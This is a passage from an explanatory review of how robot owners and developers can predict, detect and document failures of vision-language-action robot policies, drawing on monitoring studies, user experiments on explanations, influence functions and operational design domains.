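An alarm halfway through a run may still be too late to stop a vase from hitting the floor. *SAFE* compares the timing of its alarms with when people judged that a run had failed or needed help, and reports that some alarms may come before the failure. In several of its illustrated examples, though, the alarm follows a missed grasp or a dropped object.

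Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, reads hidden states, as SAFE does. It trains only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, whereas SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a sign of failure, including the normal movements at the start.

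The table shows the share of failures each monitor caught in time on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score at most 20%.

| Setting | VLA-TuG | SAFE (with memory) | STAC | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9% | 34.9% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4% | 51.2% | 17.5% | 30.1% |
| LIBERO-X, unfamiliar skill | 39.0% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 13.6% |
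| Real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | – | – |

On the real robot, neither ActProbe nor SAFE did much better than chance at warning in time. ActProbe did worse than SAFE in all the simulated settings here, although it beat SAFE in its own developers' test. The two tests define an early warning differently, and each team retrained its competitors' monitors, so buyers have reason to be wary of any ranking by a monitor's developer. The failure times are also uncertain, because a vision-language model assigned them from video.

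VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or a lack of progress, so the response can suit the problem. In one demonstration, the monitor paused a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom, and a correction to the arm's position let the robot complete the task. On unfamiliar real tasks, however, its first guess at the kind of failure was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common kind.

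### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5% of a robot's runs fail, and a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Run would succeed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are right. Successful runs are so much more common than failures that even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. With π for the share of runs that fail, the general formula, which Podolinsky and colleagues also use, is

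share of alarms that are right = π × (share of failures caught) / [π × (share of failures caught) + (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate)]

If half of all runs failed, the same monitor's alarms would be correct 89% of the time. SAFE's real-robot test had that mix, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, so the owner of a fairly reliable robot should expect a much larger share of alarms to be false than such a test suggests. That share rises as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to detect.

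An alarm that is right 30% of the time can still be worth having. In the example of the 40-euro vase, an owner without a monitor loses 50 vases in 1,000 runs, or 2,000 euros. If responding to an alarm takes 5 euros' worth of time and always saves the vase, an owner with the monitor loses 10 vases and responds 135 times, for a total of 1,075 euros. If half of the correct alarms come too late, the total rises to 1,875 euros and most of the benefit disappears. She might also stop responding, since there is a 35% chance that her first three alarms will all be false.

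The assumed 80% is also better than these monitors are likely to achieve on unfamiliar tasks. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 78% would catch 42% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of runs fail, 18% of its alarms would be right. At the same false-alarm and failure rates, a monitor with an AUC of 64%, the highest in SAFE's test on unfamiliar real tasks, would catch 22% of failures, and 10% of its alarms would be right.

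### Monitors under changed conditions

A monitor's alarms can become less reliable when the scene changes, which is also when the policy is most likely to fail. In Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots, most of the scores they tried became less accurate when the towel was crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, or was green instead of white. With thresholds set from normal runs, some scores flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, which raised their scores too. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but an owner who has just moved house has no such runs. *SAFE* also reports more false alarms on unfamiliar tasks than its limit allowed in three of five test settings.

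One remedy is to prepare the monitor for changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds objects to the scene, rewords the instruction or does both, then runs the policy again and uses these runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. The paper measures results with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. With π0-FAST on a real arm, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.75 for SAFE. With π0 it scored 0.54, compared with 0.41, but about 58% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Such an alarm would be useless to an owner, which makes F1 a poor guide when failures are this common, but a score of 0.54 is still well short of reliable detection.

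Podolinsky and colleagues' method looks for an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and timely detections above another, with at least 90% confidence that both hold. If it finds none, it sets no alarm. In simulation, for false-alarm limits of 15% or more, this happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limit. When the method set an alarm, both limits held on familiar tasks every time. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for conventional conformal methods. Part of this advantage may come from setting no alarm in the harder cases. Even then, the result is useful to an owner, because it shows before the robot starts work that the monitor can't provide the protection she wants.

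Jadhav and colleagues let the monitor keep learning. After each run, a person records whether it succeeded, and a program recalculates only the 130 weights in the last layer of the monitor's network. With few new outcomes, the result stays close to the original monitor. The alarm threshold changes only after successful runs, since only these can produce a false alarm. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm.

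This rule keeps the false-alarm rate close to the limit even if conditions change, but only over many runs. After N successful runs, the rate so far is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the limit. That is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 runs but 21 points for 100, which is almost no guarantee. In simulation, the rate was 8 to 9% overall but rose to between 19 and 37% when the light and the objects changed together.

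The learning monitor had a higher AUC than the fixed monitor in four of five simulated test suites, by 2 to 5 points. Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, in which the task or the policy version changed without notice. After the change, the fixed monitor's AUC averaged 53.6%, close to guessing, while the learning monitor's averaged 65.6%. The two did equally well for the first ten runs after the change, but by runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor's AUC was 71% and the fixed monitor's was 51%. Before any change, the learning monitor did worse than the fixed one, with 56% against 62%.

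If an alarm stops a live robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed, so the monitor loses the outcome it needs to learn from. A replay avoids this problem. An owner could let some live runs continue after an alarm, but she probably wouldn't want to when the robot is handling something fragile, such as a vase.

### Forecasts before the robot moves

To decide whether to ask the robot to do a task, the owner needs a probability of success before the robot starts, which an alarm score doesn't provide. SAFE's cumulative score, for example, grows with the length of the run, and a 10% false-alarm limit doesn't mean that a run without an alarm has a 90% chance of success.

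In tests, a policy's confidence in its own actions has predicted failure little or no better than chance. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate movements as a series of choices and give each option a probability. In *SAFE*'s simulated tests, scores based on these probabilities reached average AUCs of 54 to 62% on unfamiliar tasks, even when they covered more than the start of a run. Park and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 49 to 53% for OpenVLA. This is probably because the probabilities measure how strongly the policy favours a movement, not whether the movement will work. A policy that can pass a glass safely on either side may divide its probability between two good options, and one that has frozen at a drawer may give nearly all of it to staying still.

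Zollo and Zemel tested whether such confidence can predict success. Averaging it over several wordings of the same instruction improved its calibration. They also found that confidence is often most reliable after the robot has made some progress with the task, which is too late for an owner deciding whether to ask the robot to do it.

A developer could instead calculate a score from the first image and instruction, before the arm moves, and estimate the probability of success from how often past runs with similar scores succeeded. RoboART does something similar for a whole condition. Even 50 past runs with similar scores could leave the estimate too uncertain for deciding about the vase, and the developer would need to update it whenever the policy or the home changed. A well-calibrated estimate also helps only if people use it well, and participants who saw one in Sheidlower and colleagues'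 experiment did not clearly do so.

For a task with several steps, the forecast has to cover the whole sequence. Agia develops a planner that estimates how likely a sequence of skills is to succeed before the robot carries it out, and looks for the sequence with the highest probability. It approximates this probability by multiplying learned estimates for the individual steps. The multiplication is correct only if each estimate accounts for how the previous step changed the scene. For example, a cup that the robot has put down too near a wall may be much harder to pick up again.

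Researchers at Brigham Young University developed assumption-alignment tracking, in which a robot checks whether the assumptions behind its decision-making algorithms hold and uses the results to predict its performance. A navigation program might assume that its map is correct and that the robot's wheels don't slip. If the robot finds that the map is out of date, it can predict that it will perform worse.

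A learned policy comes with no such list of assumptions, so its developers would have to find them by testing. They already know some, such as that the camera is in its usual place and the arm starts from its usual pose. A robot could check both before every task and, if either check failed, refuse to start or ask the owner to put the camera back. These checks would not detect a slippery mug or an instruction that the policy will misread.

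## Do explanations help people predict what a robot will do?

A robot can check its camera and starting pose before a task, but only because its developers already know that these matter. Explanations might help people discover what else a policy depends on. They can show which part of an image the policy used, why the last attempt failed, or which demonstrations led to an unwanted behavior.

To test whether an explanation improves prediction, researchers give it to one group but not another, ask both groups to predict what the policy will do in new cases, and compare their predictions with what happens. Asking people whether they understand or trust the robot is easier, but their answers can be misleading. In Sheidlower and colleagues' experiment, people felt better informed even by details that did not improve their predictions.

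### Showing people the states that matter most

Someone who watches a robot for an hour mostly sees moments in which several different movements would have worked. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the policy's critical states, in which the choice of action makes a large difference. Their rule uses Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect if the policy takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A state is critical if

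(highest Q of any action) − (average Q over all actions) > t

for a chosen threshold t. Suppose that a car on an empty motorway can steer left, go straight or steer right, and that these actions are worth 9, 10 and 9. The best is 0.7 above the average. With a slow car ahead and another to the right, the values might be 9, 0 and 0, and the best is then 6 above the average. If t is 3, only the second state is critical.

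Huang and colleagues trained their policies with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy both for doing well and for acting as randomly as possible, so the policy learns to act decisively only where the choice matters. To select examples, they ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10% of states and sorted them into ten groups by similarity. They then showed people the most critical state from each group and what the policy did there.

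An initial study tested how people react to flaws in such a list, using the video game Pong and lists that the researchers had put together by hand. The 72 participants saw a correct list, one of four flawed lists, or only the statement that the policy wins 95% of games. They then rated the policy and chose in which of six situations they would take over from it.

People who saw a list that showed the policy making a wrong move trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct list (p < 0.0001 for each). A list with an important state missing did not significantly lower these ratings, even though it had no example of the policy moving up to meet a ball from above, which suggested that the policy would miss such balls. People who saw lists with missing or unnecessary states tended to take over more often, but the evidence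 is weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct list would still have taken over in a situation much like one they had just seen the policy handle well.

The main study used two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. A buyer who saw only the average crash rates would have little reason to prefer either policy.

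Each of the 60 participants saw both policies in one of three ways: in ten critical states, in random states, or in a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical. Only the group that had seen the critical states was significantly more likely to take over from the weaker policy than from the stronger one (p = 0.001). This group also tended to rate the stronger policy higher for trust and deployment, but not significantly.

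Deciding whether to take over implies a prediction about what the policy will do, so this study comes close to the test described above. But the main comparison combines all seven critical situations, so it shows that people could tell which policy was weaker, not that they knew where it would fail. That is still useful for choosing between two policies. People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take over from either policy, which is an improvement only if they stopped intervening where the policy would have succeeded without help.

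These experiments covered only simulated policies trained by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A VLA trained by imitation learning has no Q function, so a developer would first have to train one from the results of many rollouts. Huang and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which treats a state as critical if the policy almost always chooses the same action there. An imitation-trained policy may do so only because the demonstrators all did the same thing. The rule could pick out the moment when the robot freezes with its gripper on the drawer handle, which a user would recognise as a mistake, but also many harmless moments.

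### Practice helped, attention maps did not

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested how well people could predict the behavior of a neural network that answers questions about photographs. The network chooses from 1,000 possible answers and was right about 62% of the time on a standard test. Some participants predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

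People who knew nothing about the network were too optimistic. They expected a correct answer 75% of the time and were especially overconfident about counting, which such networks did badly. Their predictions were right 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success (61.5%). The experiment with household robots showed the same pattern.

In the next part, each participant worked with one question, such as "What room is this?", and 100 photographs. For the first 50, some participants learned after each prediction what the network had done. The table shows how well participants predicted on the other 50.

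| | Right or wrong? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same guess | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People after practice with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The fixed guess is "right" in the first column and the network's most common answer to that question in the second. Practice helped people find unexpected patterns in the network's answers. For example, the network tends to answer "daytime" rather than give a clock time when asked for the time, and it usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph shows.

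Other participants got the same practice plus one of three explanations. One showed the network's confidence in its five most likely answers, without naming the answers. Another highlighted the parts of the photograph and the words of the question that the network weighted most, and a third highlighted parts of the photograph using a different method. None of the explanations improved predictions significantly, and in some cases people did slightly worse than with practice alone. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

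Each explanation was tested on only 14 people per task, so a real gain of about 5 points could have gone unnoticed. A gain of that size would still be much smaller than the gain from practice, which was 13 points for predicting success and 30 for predicting the answer.

The confidence display may also have contained too little information. A program that used only the network's confidence in its top answer predicted whether that answer was right with 60% accuracy, hardly better than always guessing "right". But a second neural network, trained on about 81,000 examples, reached 81% using the probabilities of all 1,000 answers. Those probabilities contained useful information, but not in a form that people could use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest showing people the second network's prediction, which would be a forecast rather than an explanation.

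They also found that making practice easier raised people's scores during practice but lowered their scores afterwards. Some participants practised on groups of 4 to 16 photographs that had all received the same answer. They guessed that answer 69% of the time during practice, compared with 49% for people who practised on single photographs. On new single photographs, those who had practised on groups scored 42%, and those who had practised on single photographs scored 51%.

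In a shorter version without feedback, a researcher who worked on this kind of network predicted its successes and failures with 80% accuracy, while a researcher from another area of computer vision reached 60%. With only one person of each kind, this is weak evidence that experience with a particular type of system matters more than general expertise.

A robot's manufacturer could offer similar practice using recordings. For each one, the owner would see the scene and the instruction, predict the outcome and then watch the attempt. The recordings would have to be a random sample of attempts at one task by her robot's policy, because seeing only the best attempts would lead her to overestimate its success rate. The gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because the network always gives the same answer to the same photograph and question, whereas a robot's outcome is partly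 random. Some of the practice might carry over to the next version of the policy. In informal trials, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who had learned to predict one network could also predict another, but robot policies trained for the same task can have quite different weaknesses.

### Explaining a failure that has already happened

After a failure, the owner's immediate problem is getting the robot working again. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help with this. In their simulation, a robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but something stopped it. The 70 participants were asked to find the cause and a remedy, first for six failures without an explanation and then for twelve more. In the second part, most of them received one of four kinds of explanation. For a hidden object,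 these were:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because the object is hidden from view. |
| Previous and failed action | It finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden from view. |

People's diagnoses were significantly better when the explanation gave the cause than when they got no explanation (p = 0.001) or one that left the cause out (p = 0.014). The full version worked best. The improvement is partly due to reading comprehension, because the explanation states the cause people were asked to identify. But people who were told the cause also chose better remedies than those who got no explanation, even though the text didn't include the remedy.

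Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the full version from the robot's sensor readings and the status of its actions. In an office not in the training data, its explanations were exactly right about 82% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. In a second study, 41 new participants received explanations from the best run, hand-written ones or none. Those who saw the network's explanations identified causes about as well as those who saw hand-written ones, and significantly better than those who saw none.

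Knowing why a robot failed may be less useful than knowing what to do about it. In *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, 2020), 200 people tried to help a robot that had failed while fetching a cup. At each step they chose one of 17 actions and watched a recording of a real robot carrying it out. Depending on their group, they also saw suggestions of likely diagnoses, useful actions, both or neither.

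All 20 people in the group given correct action suggestions solved the problem within the 20 steps allowed. Across the ten groups, between 60% and 100% of people did so. Suggesting actions greatly improved success, with or without diagnoses. Diagnoses alone helped people identify the fault but had no clear effect on whether they fixed it, so they would have seemed successful if the study had measured only whether people understood the problem.

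In some groups, 10% or 20% of the suggestions were meant to be wrong. People did worst when the suggestions were 90% accurate, perhaps because they trusted the suggestions too much. Their performance seemed to drop less when they saw both diagnoses and actions, so Banerjee and colleagues recommend showing both. The evidence for this is weak, since each group had only 20 people and the two kinds of suggestion were always wrong at the same time.

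### Why a repair is not a forecast

Both studies tested whether people could fix a failure they had just seen. Predicting the next failure is harder because the owner has to judge a scene in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

The robots in these studies also followed scripted plans, in which each action has known requirements. If such a robot can't pick up a cup because a jug is hiding it, the owner can expect trouble with other hidden objects too. A learned policy has no known requirements like these. The π0 policy at Penn, for example, usually found a toy pineapple hidden among boxes but never found one under a cloth. "The object was hidden" could therefore be a correct explanation of one failure but a poor guide to the next attempt.

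Even a correct explanation of most failures doesn't provide a success rate. Suppose that a robot drops 5% of the mugs it lifts, and that 60% of the dropped mugs are wet. The chance of dropping a wet mug is

P(drop | wet) = P(wet | drop) × P(drop) / P(wet) = 0.6 × 0.05 / P(wet)

Suppose a robot drops a wet mug in 3% of all its mug lifts. If 30% of the mugs it lifts are wet, it drops one wet mug in ten. If only 3% are wet, it drops every one. The explanation "most failures involve a wet mug" is true in both cases, but in the first the owner can often let the robot carry on, and in the second she should always dry the mug. To tell the cases apart, she also needs to know how often the robot lifts wet mugs successfully, but a report written only after failures leaves that out.

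### Tracing a failure to the training data

Developers need a different kind of explanation, because they can change the training data. The most direct way to test whether a demonstration harms the policy is to remove it and retrain, but doing this for every demonstration would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

Agia applies them to whole demonstrations in a method called CUPID. Let J be the policy's average score when a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. The influence of a demonstration d is the rate at which J would change if d counted slightly more in training:

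influence(d) = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the training error on d changes with each of the network's weights. H describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights, and −H⁻¹∇ℓ(d) is the resulting shift in those weights. Multiplying that shift by ∇J gives its effect on the score.

No one can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on how the robot and the objects move. CUPID estimates it from rollouts. For each rollout, it calculates how much the demonstration raised or lowered the probability of the robot's actions, then multiplies this by 1 for a success or −1 for a failure. The average over all rollouts is the demonstration's score. If a demonstration made the robot's actions more likely by the same amount in each of ten rollouts, two successful and eight failed, its score is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6 times that amount, and the developer might remove it.

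Agia tested CUPID on three tasks with a real arm, using 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations for each. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and put it down first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but wasn't visible from outside. The policy always tried to slide the bin and always failed. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and a policy trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts.

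In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically so that the top book wouldn't fall. Most demonstrations of horizontal pulling had a white background, and the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white. Selecting demonstrations with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. With 25 attempts per policy, both rates are rough, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

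A method that favoured consistent, predictable demonstrations did not solve the bin problem or the book problem. It tended to keep the sliding demonstrations, which were more uniform than the pick-and-place ones. In simulated tasks, people rated the demonstrations this method selected higher than those CUPID selected, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. An expert who finds the recorded demonstrations clean therefore can't conclude that the policy will work.

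These results show that influence scores can identify the cause of a failure well enough for developers to fix it. But CUPID explained the failure with the altered bin only after it had happened. Agia tested the scores by retraining the policy, not by predicting how well it would do under new conditions. A developer who learns that the policy relies on sliding might reasonably expect trouble on a rough floor, but that would be her own prediction, and she would need to test it separately. Calculating the scores for a full dataset also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

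### Looking inside the network

Other researchers look for explanations in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates between the camera images and the movements. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that they could estimate the robot's state and actions from weighted sums of these numbers in four VLAs. They then changed the activations of π0.5 just enough to keep one of these estimates within a chosen range. In simulation and on a real arm, the robot kept to the limits better and could still do its tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) had already shown that developers can change a VLA's behaviour by changing its activations, without retraining it.

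Steering can make a robot more predictable by restricting what it does. If a developer limits how fast an arm moves, the owner has one less thing to predict. But people can't tell whether the gripper will miss the cup just by knowing where the network represents speed.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for the cause of a known failure, in which a policy reaches for an object's old position after somebody has moved it. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them into the same policy as it processed a different scene and instruction. π0.5 then followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm after the recording, and in all 50 attempts the gripper went to the old position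 and closed on air or on another block.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations represent a movement to fixed coordinates rather than a general idea such as "pick up the cup". The experiment supports this for the activations they copied, but it is weaker evidence about how the policy normally behaves. In the simulated test, they overwrote late layers of the movement-generating part of the network at every step, which might make even a policy that normally adjusts to the scene repeat the recorded movement. Moving the objects without altering the network, as Zhou and colleagues did with the salad dressing, gives better evidence that some policies memorise positions.

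A simpler experiment in the same study is more useful for forecasting. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of attempts on one group of LIBERO tasks, but in only 12% on another group, where the same scene allows several tasks. This supports the idea that policies rely on the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't make the task clear. An owner could use that rule, though the researchers found it by running the policy, not by reading its activations. The rule doesn't fit every policy equally well, since π0.5 fell to 22% on the first group when its instruction was empty.

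In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 respond to changes in wording. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed only the instruction. They then restored the activations from the original instruction in one layer at a time and measured how much closer this brought the model's output to the demonstrated action. Replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the instruction strongly affected both models, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. π0.5 was more sensitive to verbs and GR00T to nouns.

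These results might lead someone to predict that π0.5 will carry on with a familiar task when asked for something that isn't there. But Wulff and Cangelosi did not run the robots, and they note that their method shows whether the instruction affects the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly. They also tried a faster approximation of the method, which worked well for GR00T but not for π0.5, so developers can't assume that a tool tested on one model will be reliable on another.

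None of these results shows that failures in new conditions can be forecast. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested control, and Grant and colleagues proposed an explanation for failures that earlier benchmarks had already found. In a proper test, researchers would use the activations to forecast success rates under new conditions before running the robot.

RoboART, the method that compares edited photographs with normal ones, comes closest to this, because its forecasts use the policy's own internal representation of a scene. But the only reason it gives for a forecast is that the network represents the changed scene differently from normal ones. Monitors that read hidden states also use a network's internal numbers, but they evaluate an attempt that has already begun.

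## How should a robot's limits be written down and kept up to date?

Trial and simulation results help an owner only if somebody writes them up in a document she can check before giving the robot a job. Makers of self-driving vehicles already document their systems' limits, and robot makers could borrow much of their method.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. It covers road types, speeds, weather, time of day and other traffic. For example, an airport shuttle's ODD might consist of two named service roads, speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight, and dry weather or light rain. If it starts to snow, the shuttle has left its ODD, even if it is still driving well, and must hand over to a driver or stop safely. The 2023 standard ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD for road vehicles.

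An ODD is not the same as an operating envelope. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, whereas the envelope depends on how well the policy performs. If D is the ODD and t is the lowest acceptable success rate, the manufacturer needs

D ⊆ E(t)

so that every permitted condition lies inside the envelope. It can always meet this requirement by permitting less.

Much of this carries over to a robot arm. Its maker can specify the table height, the lighting, the camera positions and how close people may stand, and the robot can check some of these itself. The tasks are harder to specify. A self-driving car always does the same job, so its ODD only has to describe the conditions it drives in, but a VLA accepts any instruction. Nobody can list in advance every task an owner might think of or every object in her kitchen. Even the wording of a request can decide whether the robot succeeds, as with the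 toy toilet at Penn.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes extending the ODD to a "site envelope" with spatial, operational and cognitive boundaries. A hospital delivery robot may be inside its map but outside its operational boundary because the lifts are overloaded. An arm may be strong enough to lift an object but outside its cognitive boundary because its policy can't distinguish a prohibited item from an ordinary one. A robot that crosses any boundary should detect this and either restrict what it does or ask for help.

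Ando, who works at a Panasonic research centre, presents no new data and acknowledges that VLAs may be overconfident outside their competence. The cognitive boundary is therefore the hardest to monitor, and today's failure monitors are too unreliable on unfamiliar tasks to do so. A cruder solution is for the maker to list the tasks and objects it has tested, and for the robot to ask before attempting anything else. This makes a general-purpose robot somewhat less appealing, but the owner knows which requests are backed by evidence.

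### A statement for a can-shelving robot

Sheidlower and colleagues followed their online experiment with a study in a university lobby, where 14 people watched a real robot arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. The arm's learned policy usually succeeded, but sometimes the arm hovered over a can or pressed the gripper into it, pushed the can into the shelf itself, or dropped it on the table.

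The following one-page envelope statement is for an imaginary robot with the same job. All the results are invented, and the intervals are exact 95% intervals for the success rate.

| Condition | Successes | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: soup can, shelf at 90 cm, ceiling light | 95 of 100 | 89–98% |
| Desk lamp only | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| Shelf already half full | 16 of 20 | 56–94% |
| Tall, narrow cans | 15 of 20 | 51–91% |
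| Shelf 10 cm higher | 9 of 20 | 23–68% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the can on the shelf" |
| Meaning of success | Can upright on the shelf within 90 seconds, nothing else moved, no human help |
| Version | Policy 3.2, standard gripper, cameras in their factory positions |
| Time per can | Usually 40 seconds |
| Common failures | 27 in 180 attempts: missed or pushed the can (14), pushed it into the shelf (9), dropped it (4) |
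| Worst failure in the trials | One dropped can rolled off the table onto the floor |
| Worst plausible failure | A can falls on someone's foot, or the arm hits a hand |
| Untested | Glass jars, wet or dented cans, direct sun, people reaching in, other instructions, two changes at once |
| Valid until | Any change to the policy, gripper or cameras |

At two minutes each, the 180 attempts take six hours, which is practical for a manufacturer. An owner with a standard shelf can leave the robot alone if she accepts an 89% success rate. If her shelf is higher, she should stay nearby or lower the shelf. The result for tall cans is too uncertain to show whether she can leave the robot alone with them, so the manufacturer should test those next.

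Trials can't supply the entry for the worst plausible failure. Nobody was hurt in the 180 attempts, but that result is compatible with an injury rate of up to 1.7%, or about one in 60. Somebody has to identify the danger beforehand and decide how to prevent it, for example by limiting the arm's speed.

### What owners want to know

Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that evaluations routinely report both common and worst-case failures. They also recommend giving users real data on similar tasks, an estimate for the task they are asking about, and details such as speed. The draft gives the failures and the speed. People in the lobby also asked how much space and installation the robot would need, and a conventional data sheet could include both. One person worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. The draft has no entry for floors, but an owner with tiles can infer the risk from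 its report of a can rolling off the table.

The draft leaves out estimates for untested tasks, although an owner who wants the robot to handle a glass jar would want one. Forecasts from edited photographs cover only visible changes to a task the policy has learned, and in the online experiment, success on one task was a poor predictor of success on a similar one. An entry of "untested" is more useful than an estimate until the maker can show that its estimates are calibrated for new tasks.

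Existing evaluations contain only some of the information needed for this page. Nearly all give success rates, and most give the number of attempts. Benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus vary one condition at a time, but in simulation. The Toyota team reported the uncertainty of its results, and GRASP Lab described common failures in detail. Evaluations much less often include worst-case failures or lists of untested conditions.

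Ando suggests adding a "deployment-evidence card" to robotics papers. It would list the number and type of human interventions, the effort needed for setup, what the robot does when something goes wrong, and known exclusions. Researchers would write "not measured" for anything they did not measure, which takes almost no effort and keeps readers from mistaking a missing result for a good one.

### Why the statement goes out of date

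A programmer who changes one function in a hand-written program can often work out which movements the change affects. Further training of a policy can change millions of weights at once, so an update meant to improve how the robot handles tall cans may make it worse at handling ordinary ones. Nobody can tell from a description of the update which rows of the table are still correct.

Hardware changes have similar effects. A new gripper touches the can in different places and looks different to the wrist camera. Somebody cleaning the shelf can also move a camera, and moved cameras were among the most harmful changes in the LIBERO-Plus tests. The robot could detect a moved camera by comparing the live image with a stored picture of its empty workspace.

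After a software update, the developer needs a regression test, which repeats old tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Suppose she repeats the standard condition 20 times and rejects the update if four or more runs fail. The table shows how often she would reject it.

| True success rate after the update | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 95%, as before | 1.6% |
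| 85% | 35% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Twenty attempts will therefore detect a collapse in the success rate but will usually miss a drop from 95% to 85%, which triples the number of failures. Detecting that drop 80% of the time takes about 140 attempts with each version. Most developers won't run that many by hand for every row and every update. They could run the larger test in simulation and use the real robot only for the standard condition and the rows with the weakest results.

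Ando would also require new tests after changes to the prompt, the map or the safety monitor. Readiness for updates is treated as a gate, and a robot that fails a gate isn't ready for use, however well it does its task. This is stricter than averaging all the results into one score, where a high success rate could hide a missing safety test.

### Logs of stops and interventions

Between tests, a log can show that the statement of the robot's limits is out of date. Each entry should record the time, the software version, the instruction, why the robot stopped, who helped and how long recovery took. The log must also count the attempts that needed no help, because the number of stops means little without the total number of attempts.

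Suppose people had to step in 6 times in 300 attempts with version 3.2 and 9 times in 150 attempts with version 3.3, a rise from 2% to 6%. If the update had made no difference, each of the 15 interventions would have had a one-in-three chance of coming after it, and nine or more would have done so only about 3% of the time. The developer has good reason to investigate, although the rate could also have risen because the owner started giving the robot harder jobs.

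Intervention counts can also make a robot look more independent than it is. Ando gives the examples of an engineer who keeps restarting a robot and an operator who rewrites its instructions after it misunderstands them. If nobody records this work, the robot appears to run by itself until the next customer finds that it needs the same help. Ando therefore recommends using automatic records wherever possible instead of relying on people's memories.

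### What deployment records show

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, is the broadest recent review. It rates robots on 14 tasks, using a scale from early research to production deployment. Of the tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached production. Interviews with roboticists suggested that it is over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. None of the six household tasks had got further than "validated in lab".

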